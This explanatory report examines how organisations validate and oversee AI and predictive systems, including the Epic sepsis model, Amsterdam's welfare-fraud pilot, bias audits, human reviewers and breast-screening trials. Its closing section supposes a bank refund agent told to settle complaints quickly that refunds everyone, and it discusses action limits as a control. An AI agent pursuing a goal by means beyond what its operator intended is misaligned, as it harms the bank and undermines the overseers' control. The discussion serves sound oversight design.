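The flexibility looks sensible for small banks and minor models, but the exclusion of generative AI and agents is harder to defend. Outcomes analysis is difficult when a system writes letters instead of predicting defaults, so the methods would have to differ. The regulators could still have kept the parts about stating what the system is for and letting an independent expert object to it, since those would work for any technology.

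### Getting information from vendors

A bank that buys a model may not get the code, data or method, because the vendor treats them as trade secrets. Under SR 26-2, the bank should still understand the model's design, development data and performance, have someone validate it, and compare its output with actual outcomes.

If the vendor refuses to help, the bank can still test the product from outside by running old applications through it and comparing the scores with actual repayments. This can show that the score predicts repayment poorly for self-employed borrowers, but not why, and it won't show much about groups who rarely borrowed from the bank before.

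A large bank can make documentation a condition of the contract, but a small one usually has to accept whatever the vendor provides. Independent Banker's *AI risk management guides for community banks* suggests questions that small banks can ask vendors about training data. The Consumer Bankers Association wants banks to be allowed to share supervisory information with their vendors, so that the vendors can help answer examiners. Regulators are also revising their guidance on suppliers. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies seek comment on proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced a draft in September, and its *Agencies extend comment period for proposed third-party risk management guidance* (2026) announced more time for comments in November.

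Hospitals have the same difficulty. A US rule that took effect in January 2025 required makers of certified health-record software to let hospitals see 31 items of information about each predictive tool they supply, including what data it was trained on and how it was tested. In December 2025 the US health department proposed dropping this requirement. Once the EU's postponed duties begin to apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits.

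### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a hospital tool failing an independent test is a model that predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. Sepsis can kill within days, and early antibiotics help. Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records, developed the model using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model recalculates each patient's risk every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although Epic had published little about how well it worked.

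Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on records from the University of Michigan's hospital. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores with a definition of sepsis that drew on official US criteria. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%.

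The researchers measured the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63 in Michigan.

At an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 33% of the patients who developed sepsis (its sensitivity) and missed the other 1,709. It also flagged 17% of the patients who never had sepsis, a specificity of 83%. It would have raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were correct. Doctors also often acted before the model did. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom staff had not given antibiotics in time.

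Epic objected that the study left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. This is a fair point about how hospitals should use the product, but it also implies that they shouldn't rely on the figures from the sales material.

### How the share of true alerts depends on the ward

The 12% follows from the same arithmetic as the credit score's flags in two towns. It depends on sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, which is the share of patients who have the condition. In 1,000 hospital stays like those in Michigan, about 66 involve sepsis. The model flags 33% of them, or 22. It also flags 17% of the other 934, or 159. That makes 181 alerts, of which 22 are right. In general:

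share of true alerts = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Suppose the hospital installs the same tool on other wards, and its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The intensive care unit and surgical ward below are invented examples.

| Per 1,000 stays | Cases of sepsis | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
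|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care unit | 200 | 66 | 136 | 33% |
| Michigan's hospital | 66 | 22 | 159 | 12% |
| Routine surgical ward | 20 | 7 | 167 | 4% |

In intensive care, staff find one real case for every three alerts they check. On the surgical ward they check about 26 to find one, and after a few weeks of that, many nurses will stop hurrying to respond. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the model already misses two-thirds of cases and would then miss more.

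Sensitivity and specificity vary in practice, so a hospital can't replace a local test with this formula. Lyons and colleagues (2023) studied the Epic model across nine hospitals in one US network and found areas under the curve from 0.55 to 0.73. The model tended to do worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients, perhaps because very ill people look similar in the data whether or not they have sepsis. In the formula, higher prevalence raises the share of alerts that are true, but the sicker patients who come with it can make the model less accurate.

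### Later versions and local validation

Epic overhauled the model in 2022. It changed the definition of when sepsis begins, made the model less dependent on whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own data before using it. Local training should improve the fit, but it also means hospitals no longer run quite the same model, so a good result in Michigan is even weaker evidence of how the model will perform at a hospital in Ohio.

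The antibiotics matter because a model can look accurate by picking up what doctors already suspect. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the original model on about 77,000 Michigan patients. Using predictions from the whole hospital stay, it ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87% of the time. This fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, little better than chance, when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. A validator who ignores the timing of predictions could approve a tool that tells doctors what they already know.

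A tool that predicts poorly can still be useful. At a hospital in Cleveland, Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) ran a randomised trial with 598 emergency patients. For half of them, staff and a pharmacist saw the Epic model's warnings. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours for the rest. Unlike the Michigan studies, the trial could measure whether care got faster. But it was one small trial in one department, where a pharmacist was ready to act on each warning, so it is weak evidence about hospitals that only switch the alerts on.

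Local testing has since become more common. *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, mostly from the supplier of their health records software. Of these, 61% had checked accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with more money and technical staff were more likely to have run these checks. In a federal survey for 2024, 82% of hospitals with predictive AI reported evaluating its accuracy. Both surveys relied on hospitals' own reports, and an "evaluation" could be anything from a year of silent testing to a few hours reviewing the vendor's data.

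A hospital that builds its own model has the documentation but no outsider to question it. Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* describes the proposal as a middle way between regulating these models like commercial devices and leaving them unregulated. Three experts RAPS interviewed supported the proposal.

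### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Validation can also stop a system before it goes into regular use. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo, Geiger and Braun, 2025) describes one such case, in which the city wanted software to flag social assistance applications that should be checked for mistakes or fraud. Dutch officials had good reason to be careful, because the national tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly by using a risk-scoring algorithm.

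The city's team trained a model called Smart Check on about 3,400 past investigations. The model used 15 characteristics of an applicant and left out gender, nationality and age. The team chose a type of model whose reasoning people can inspect, paid consultants to review the work, and asked benefit recipients what they thought. A flag led only to an investigation by a person, so the software couldn't refuse anyone.

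Although the model didn't use nationality, in tests on past cases it wrongly flagged migrants more often than Dutch applicants, presumably because other characteristics carried some of the same information. The team then reweighted the training cases until the gap shrank, and the city approved a live trial.

For three months in 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. The model was biased again, but in the opposite direction, and now wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also flagged more people than the caseworkers did, but was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The city ended the project that November, after spending roughly half a million euros.

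The tests on old cases had suggested that the team had corrected the bias, but results from new applicants showed that it had not. A correction that works on past cases can fail when the mix of applicants changes. The comparison with caseworkers was at least as important, because even a fair model would have put extra people under investigation without benefit if it found no more errors than caseworkers did.

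An advisory council that included benefit recipients had opposed the project from the start, arguing that the city shouldn't treat people who ask for help as suspects. No validation result could settle that objection. But ending the pilot left the choice with caseworkers, whose own biases the city had examined much less closely than the model's.

### Checks from outside

The city could act on a bad result because its politicians were willing to. A hospital or bank that has built its plans around a system may be less willing, and its internal validators work for it. External reviewers are more independent, but somebody pays them too, and their powers vary.

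| Who checks | Who pays | Access | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital accreditor | The hospital, through fees | Visits, records and staff interviews | Can withdraw accreditation, but its AI guidance is voluntary |
| State bank examiner | Mostly the banks, through compulsory fees | A legal right to the bank's records | Can demand corrections and issue orders |
| Netherlands Court of Audit | The state | A legal right to government information | Publishes a report; parliament can press the minister |
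| New York bias auditor | The employer or the software vendor | Whatever data the client supplies | The employer publishes the figures and may keep using the tool |

The Joint Commission accredits most US hospitals, which need accreditation or a government inspection to receive payments from Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. In September 2025 it published guidance on responsible AI with the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The two organisations ask hospitals to set up AI governance, check whether a tool suits their patients, test it for bias, monitor it and report safety problems. Hospitals can ignore the guidance and keep their accreditation. The organisations also planned detailed playbooks and a voluntary certification, but the hospitals that volunteer are likely to be the ones that already test their tools.

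If the guidance became a condition of accreditation, hospitals would have to take it seriously because Medicare money would depend on it. Small hospitals would then have to pay for tests that many can't run, and accreditors would need surveyors who can tell a sound validation from one that merely has a lot of paperwork.

**State bank examiners.** On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS) published a framework for inspecting AI. It contains risk tiers, questions for examiners to ask and documents for them to request (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). It also covers nonbank financial firms that hold state licences, according to the announcement carried by Targeted News Service.

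This framework reaches many of the banks that SR 26-2 mostly leaves out. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. The CSBS's *2025 annual report* counts 3,472 of these state-supervised banks, with $8.38 trillion in assets, or about $2.4 billion each on average, far below the $30 billion line. These banks are the least likely to employ anyone who can validate a model. An examiner who asks to see the vendor's test results at least gives a small bank a reason to request them. But examiners don't have to use the questions, and the framework is too new for anyone to know whether banks' testing has improved.

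**Public audit offices.** The Netherlands Court of Audit developed basic requirements for government algorithms in 2021. In 2022 it applied them to nine algorithms that agencies were using, including some that help decide on benefits. Only three met all the requirements. The other six had problems such as poor control over the algorithm's performance, possible bias and weak security. The police, for example, had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will happen.

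The Court's auditors could look inside the agencies and publish what they found, even if the agencies objected. But they examined only nine systems, compared with the 433 AI systems in their 2024 survey, and the Court can't order an agency to stop using one. Its reports rely on embarrassment, which puts more pressure on a minister facing parliament than on an official whose system is little known.

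**Compulsory bias audits.** New York City's Local Law 144 concerns hiring software, but it offers the clearest evidence of what happens when a law makes firms commission their own auditors. Since July 2023, an employer using certain automated tools to screen candidates has needed an independent bias audit done within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool.

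The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.30 ÷ 0.50, or 0.6. US agencies have traditionally treated a ratio under 0.8 as a warning sign. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.6 has complied, although it may face a claim under ordinary discrimination law. The audit doesn't test whether the tool picks good employees.

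For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it applies only if a tool replaces or substantially assists human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell a firm that is breaking the law from one the law doesn't cover. An employer that gets a bad audit also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover the tool.

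The city did little to detect non-compliance. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years. Candidates were unlikely to complain about tools that employers had not told them about, and when the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, staff misdirected three-quarters of them.

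## Human review of individual decisions

Even a system that passes validation gets some cases wrong, and the validator can't predict which ones. Many organisations therefore have a person approve, change or reject each output. Loan officers do this when they sign a refusal like Marta's, and radiologists do it when they read a scan that software has marked.

### What a reviewer needs

To catch an error, a reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the system. Marta's officer had her bank statements, which showed that her takings recovered every March. An officer with only the score and an AI-written summary would have had nothing to check the score against. An explanation of the score isn't independent evidence either. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?* that many explanation methods only approximate how a model reached its answer, and that two methods can give contradictory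 explanations of the same prediction. A persuasive explanation may make reviewers trust a wrong answer more.

Reviewers also need time, and enough knowledge of the subject and the system to interpret what they read. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) compares the work to detecting a signal, where the relevant clue has to be available and the reviewer has to notice and understand it before stepping in. The paper warns that productivity targets can reward quick acceptance. In five minutes, Marta's officer could perhaps read her statements or write a justification for overruling the score, but probably not both.

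Reviewers need the authority to refuse an output, and must not suffer for using it. A bank can grant this authority in its policy and still undermine it in its software, for example by letting officers accept a score with one click but requiring a form and a manager's signature to overrule it.

From 2014, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change a profile, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015) reported that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Later accounts attributed this to clerks' lack of time, their fear of managers' reactions and their belief that the software was objective. Poland abolished the system in 2019.

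Approving every AI recommendation may not legally count as human review. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *What meaningful human oversight of AI should look like* (2022) summarises guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, which expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation against all the input data and other relevant factors. If the review is only a "token gesture", the decision still counts as solely automated, and European data protection law restricts such decisions. In 2025 the UK put a similar test of "meaningful human involvement" into statute.

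### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

Article 14 is mainly a duty on providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and either build in the necessary measures or tell the deployer which ones to take. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee the system must be able to:

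- understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available information shows it to be wrong. The EU AI Act describes it slightly more broadly, as any automatic or excessive reliance on the output. The European Commission's draft, quoted by Pinsent Masons, called for overseers to "fully understand" the system. The final text changed this to "properly understand", a more realistic standard for machine learning.

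Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require a person to approve every output, so for some systems it may be enough that someone monitors the system and can step in. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

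*EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the 2026 amendment left these duties unchanged for the listed uses. Neither Article 14 nor the deployer's duties in Article 26 specify how long a reviewer should have for each case or what share of errors they should catch. While the Act was still a proposal, The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* called for compulsory testing, but the final text doesn't specifically require anyone to test reviewers. Johann Laux, who researches oversight law, said on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026 that a company can tick a box to confirm that it gave a reviewer two pages of instructions, but can only find out whether the instructions worked by testing the reviewer afterwards.

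### When review removes more errors than it adds

Reviewers also sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. In a hypothetical example, a benefits agency's system makes 10,000 recommendations, 500 of them wrong. Reviewers correct 40% of the wrong ones, which removes 200 errors, but they also overturn 3% of the 9,500 right ones, which adds 285. The agency ends up with 585 errors, 85 more than without review.

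To find out when review helps, let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that reviewers correct, and *f* the share of right ones that they overturn. Review reduces the number of errors if:

c × e > f × (1 − e), or equivalently e > f ÷ (c + f)

With *c* at 40% and *f* at 3%, review helps only if the system is wrong more than about 7% of the time. For review to help at the agency's 5% error rate, reviewers would have to correct more than 57% of the errors or overturn fewer than 2.1% of the right recommendations. The table shows how the same reviewers would affect systems with different error rates.

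| System's error rate | Errors before review | Removed | Added | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 |
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 |

As a system becomes more accurate, reviewers must take more care not to overturn its correct answers, because there are more of them and fewer errors to catch. An agency that upgrades its software but keeps the same review procedure could therefore end up with worse decisions than the software would make alone.

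The formula treats all errors as equally harmful, which they seldom are. If all 10,000 recommendations were refusals, the reviewers' changes would lead the agency to pay 200 eligible people and 285 ineligible ones. An agency that considers a wrongful refusal more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a wrongful payment should keep these reviewers, even though they increase the total number of errors.

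### People and AI working together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but about 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Combinations tended to outperform both when the people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. They also did worse on decisions than on creating content.

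The right comparison depends on the choice an organisation faces. A hospital deciding whether to give its doctors a tool should compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't. A benefits agency checking whether its reviewers improve on the software should compare the reviewed decisions with the software's own. Vaccaro and colleagues found losses in this second kind of comparison.

Most of those experiments predate today's language models. In a later trial that Sánchez reviews, 50 doctors worked through written cases, and half of the doctors had access to GPT-4. Those with access scored a median of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't test why the doctors gained almost nothing from having access to it, but they may have asked poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that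 contradicted their first impression.

Newer trials are more encouraging. In *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, Goh and colleagues (2025) gave 92 doctors cases about managing patients' care. Those with GPT-4 scored about 6.5 percentage points higher than those without. This trial also used written cases, and models have improved a great deal since. Better models make assistance more valuable, but they also make it harder for a reviewer to improve on their output.

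### Automation bias and the opposite mistake

The clearest demonstration of automation bias in Sánchez's review is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023). They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%, which shows that experience is only partial protection. These figures don't show how often radiologists go wrong in practice, because real systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40 and no patient was at risk.

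A system can also mislead reviewers by failing to mark a problem. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and had an unusually high share of AI errors, but its result matters for any reviewer who looks mainly at what the software marks.

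Awareness of automation bias, which Article 14 calls for, is probably not enough to prevent it. In another trial, 44 doctors with 20 hours of AI training could consult a language model on six cases. For some of the doctors, the researchers had planted serious errors in the model's advice on three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the rest. All the doctors had taken the training, so the trial can't show how much it helped.

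Reviewers can also ignore a system that is right. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) tested this for the EU's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. First, 528 members of the public, acting as applicants, did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would perform well. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while a "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

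The professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed. A third worked without AI, a third saw recommendations from the fair version, and a third saw recommendations from the generic one. The researchers told those who saw recommendations which version they had and that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

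Despite this warning, they were no less likely to follow the generic AI than others were to follow the fair one. Without AI, the professionals had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while those using the generic AI favoured men. The generic AI also biased choices against Italians, and the fair AI didn't reduce bias by nationality.

Yet even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more often than chance. Most would have earned more by always following the AI, so Gaudeul and colleagues describe the main problem as aversion to algorithms rather than automation bias. However, the AI was trained on the same small pool of applicants that it graded, so following it may have paid better than following a real lending system would. The experiment still shows that reviewers can reject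 much of a system's good advice while adopting its bias.

The 13 professionals who gave follow-up interviews put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. Loan officers rarely get this feedback on applicants they refuse.

### Showing the answer first or last

An organisation can make reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's. For example, a bank officer would read an applicant's file and choose "approve" or "refuse" before the software revealed its score. Any disagreement would then be visible, and the bank could send the file to a second officer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that this and other designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance, although participants liked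 the most effective designs least.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) compared the two orders in a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and a language model each assessed a case, and the model then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians who saw the model's opinion before giving their own scored 85%, those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, and a group with conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance. The model scored 90% by itself, so the trial is weak evidence on whether answering first protects people from bad advice, which is the main reason to choose that slower design.

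### Reviewing only the uncertain cases

Reviewers can also concentrate on the cases with the most uncertain recommendations. Suppose the benefits agency's system marks 1,000 of its 10,000 recommendations as uncertain, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. The same reviewers would correct 120 errors and add 21, leaving 401 errors, compared with 585 if they reviewed every case. Review helps here because 30% of the recommendations they check are wrong, well above the 7% threshold.

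Referring uncertain cases to human reviewers works only if the system's uncertainty is a good guide to its errors, because reviewers won't see the errors it makes with high confidence. A system trained on salaried borrowers may be confidently wrong about self-employed ones, so the agency or bank should also review a random sample of high-confidence cases. Researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, consider human judgement indispensable in ambiguous loan applications, but the software may assign high confidence to an application that a loan officer would find ambiguous.

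### Two readers, or AI that decides who needs two

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram. If each missed 30% of cancers and their mistakes were unrelated, together they would miss only 9%. In practice, the figure is higher because a faint tumour is hard for both to see. Double reading is also expensive, so researchers have tried several ways of using AI to reduce the radiologists' work.

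The largest completed randomised trial is MASAI, in Sweden, which assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. In the AI group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. One radiologist read mammograms scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for them. About 90% of examinations went to one reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means about 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, and measured reading work was 44% lower.

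Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results, which cover the cancers that screening missed. The main measure was interval cancers, those diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening.

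| | AI-supported screening | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% in AusDoc's headline is the difference between the two interval cancer rates. But the 95% confidence interval for their ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the true effect could be anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported screening wasn't more than 20% worse, and they succeeded, but they didn't show that it reduces interval cancers.

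Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but only 11 fewer appeared as interval cancers. Some of the others would probably have been found at the next screening, and finding them earlier may help. Some may never have caused harm, and the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the cases from that of highlighting suspicious areas. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) notes that all the women lived in Sweden and the radiologists were fairly experienced.

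The Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study tested other ways of dividing the reading between radiologists and AI. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist plus AI found at least as many cancers as two radiologists, within the study's margin, and so did AI alone. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes another part of the study, in which AI acted as a third reader alongside two radiologists who couldn't see its results. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This arrangement outperformed ordinary double reading and kept the radiologists' judgement independent, but it saved no reading time.

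A British trial called EDITH is testing AI in place of the second mammogram reader, with 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). The Royal College of Radiologists warned in *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* that the tool wouldn't meet the immediate need for more radiologists. Gommers says that MASAI doesn't support replacing radiologists, because at least one of them read every mammogram.

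### Whether reviewers lose their skills

A reviewer who relies on a system for long enough may become worse at checking it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, when doctors used it for some colonoscopies but not for these. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

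The study doesn't prove that AI caused the fall. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the before and after groups of patients differed in sex and use of sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences, but others may remain. They also didn't report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which strongly affects what doctors find. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different colonoscopy study, interprets that study's results as evidence that doctors learn from AI over time.

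There is too little evidence to say that reviewers generally lose their skills from relying on AI. But the possibility is serious enough for hospitals to have staff do some cases without AI and compare the results over time, so that they can detect any decline before a long outage forces staff to work unaided.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and government, rejects human review as the main safeguard for government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. Requiring an official to review a questionable algorithm's output therefore provides little protection, and Green says such policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" (quoted in Kandikatla and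 Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). They also make it easy to blame the official who signed the decision. Laux uses Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs blame for a technology's failure, as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

Green would replace this with institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and give evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with their approval. Canada's rule that a person must decide at Level III would fail this test unless the department could show that its officers catch the system's errors.

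Gaube and colleagues accept that oversight often fails and can create an illusion of control, but they think organisations can design it to work. They recommend several layers of oversight: a radiologist corrects individual reports, a second group looks for patterns across many cases, and compliance staff enforce the rules. They applied a planning template based on this idea to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it revealed a risk that two reviewers would each leave responsibility to the other. Finding such a gap is useful, but it doesn't show that the template reduces errors. Kandikatla and Radeljić also defend human review, and would match its form to the risk of each system.

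Like Green, Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it reduces harm. They differ mainly on what an agency may do before it has evidence of that. The MASAI trial shows that a well-designed division of work can succeed, but its reviewers were specialists looking at images, and researchers could later count the cancers they missed. Nobody has run a comparable trial on benefit decisions, where errors are harder to establish and officers may have less power to object. For those decisions, Green is right to require the agency to provide the evidence first.

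The weakness of Green's proposal is that public review takes time and expertise, and meanwhile the old procedure stays in place, with errors that perhaps nobody has measured. Institutional review also can't replace an official who notices that one claimant's file belongs to someone else, so an agency that approves a system in the way Green suggests may still need people for such cases.

### Measuring how well reviewers do

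The override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change, is the easiest figure to collect, but it does not distinguish correct overrides from mistaken ones. In the benefits example, reviewers overrode 200 wrong recommendations and 285 right ones, a rate of 4.85%. A second team could have the same rate by overriding 485 wrong recommendations and no right ones, which would leave 15 errors instead of 585.

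A low override rate is just as ambiguous. If reviewers change 0.5% of outputs, the system may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving whatever they see. The Polish figure looks bad only because researchers also knew about the clerks' working conditions. A sudden change is more informative, such as when one officer stops overriding or overrides double after a software update. Managers shouldn't set a target override rate, because reviewers can meet it by changing borderline cases at random.

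Seeded test cases measure reviewers more directly. The organisation puts cases with known errors into the normal queue and counts how many the reviewers catch. Airport security does this by adding fake images of weapons to scans of bags. The errors should resemble the system's real ones, and reviewers should know that tests happen but not which cases are tests. The organisation must remove each test case before it affects a real person.

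A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers catch errors. If they catch 4 of 10 seeded errors, their true rate could be from about 12% to 74%, but if they catch 40 of 100, it is probably between 30% and 50%. The organisation also needs to know how often reviewers overturn right answers, which it can estimate by having experts reassess a random sample of ordinary cases without seeing the system's answer. This takes a larger sample because the rate is low. If reviewers wrongly overturn 3 of 100 right recommendations, the true rate could be roughly 1% to 9%, and in the benefits example the difference between 2% and 3% determines whether review helps.

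The time spent on each case can show that a review was too fast to be genuine. A bank officer who approves a 30-page file in 20 seconds hasn't read it. A long time is much weaker evidence of a careful review, since the file may have been left open during a break. It also helps to compare how long approvals and overrides take. If overrides take ten minutes longer because of paperwork, the process discourages officers from disagreeing with the AI, and the bank should shorten the form before it retrains them.

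Sánchez proposes tracking both disagreement with the system and performance without it as safety indicators, but says this still needs testing. In the meantime, a hospital or agency can put its own catch rate and overturn rate into the formula above. If review adds more errors than it removes, the organisation can try reviewing only the uncertain cases, or giving its reviewers better evidence and more time, and then measure again.

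## Supervision of systems that act without approval of each step

Some systems act too fast or too often for a reviewer to approve each decision. A bank has a second or two to accept or refuse a card payment at the till, and EU rules require it to complete an instant euro payment within ten seconds. No one can read a file in that time, so software blocks suspected fraud by itself. In other work the obstacle is volume. AI agents that refund customers for mistaken charges or update hospital patients' records could wait for approval, but checking every action might take nearly as many staff as doing the work by hand.

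The organisation moves from a human in the loop, who approves each step, to a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in. Some errors will take effect before anyone sees them, so oversight has to limit how much damage they do and how long they continue.

A person on the loop needs the practical ability to intervene as well as the authority. Suppose a bank has an agent that issues 400 refunds an hour. An employee watching them has nine seconds for each and will rarely notice a wrong one. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the user sets an agent's goal while the agent chooses the means. If the bank tells its agent to settle complaints quickly, the agent might refund everyone who complains. The bank therefore has to restrict the agent's actions as well as its goal.

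### Limits on what an agent can do

The bank begins with a written list of permitted actions. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC's November 2026 framework for examiners suggests that such a list may cover what the agent is and isn't designed to do, who may start it, which data and systems it may use, which actions it could take, and when a person has to review or suspend it. For the refund agent, the list might allow refunds of duplicate charges and late fees to the card used to pay them, and rule out changing an address or adding a payee.

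The bank should build this list into its payment system, which can then reject anything not on it. A written instruction to the agent gives less protection because the agent may interpret it differently from one case to the next.

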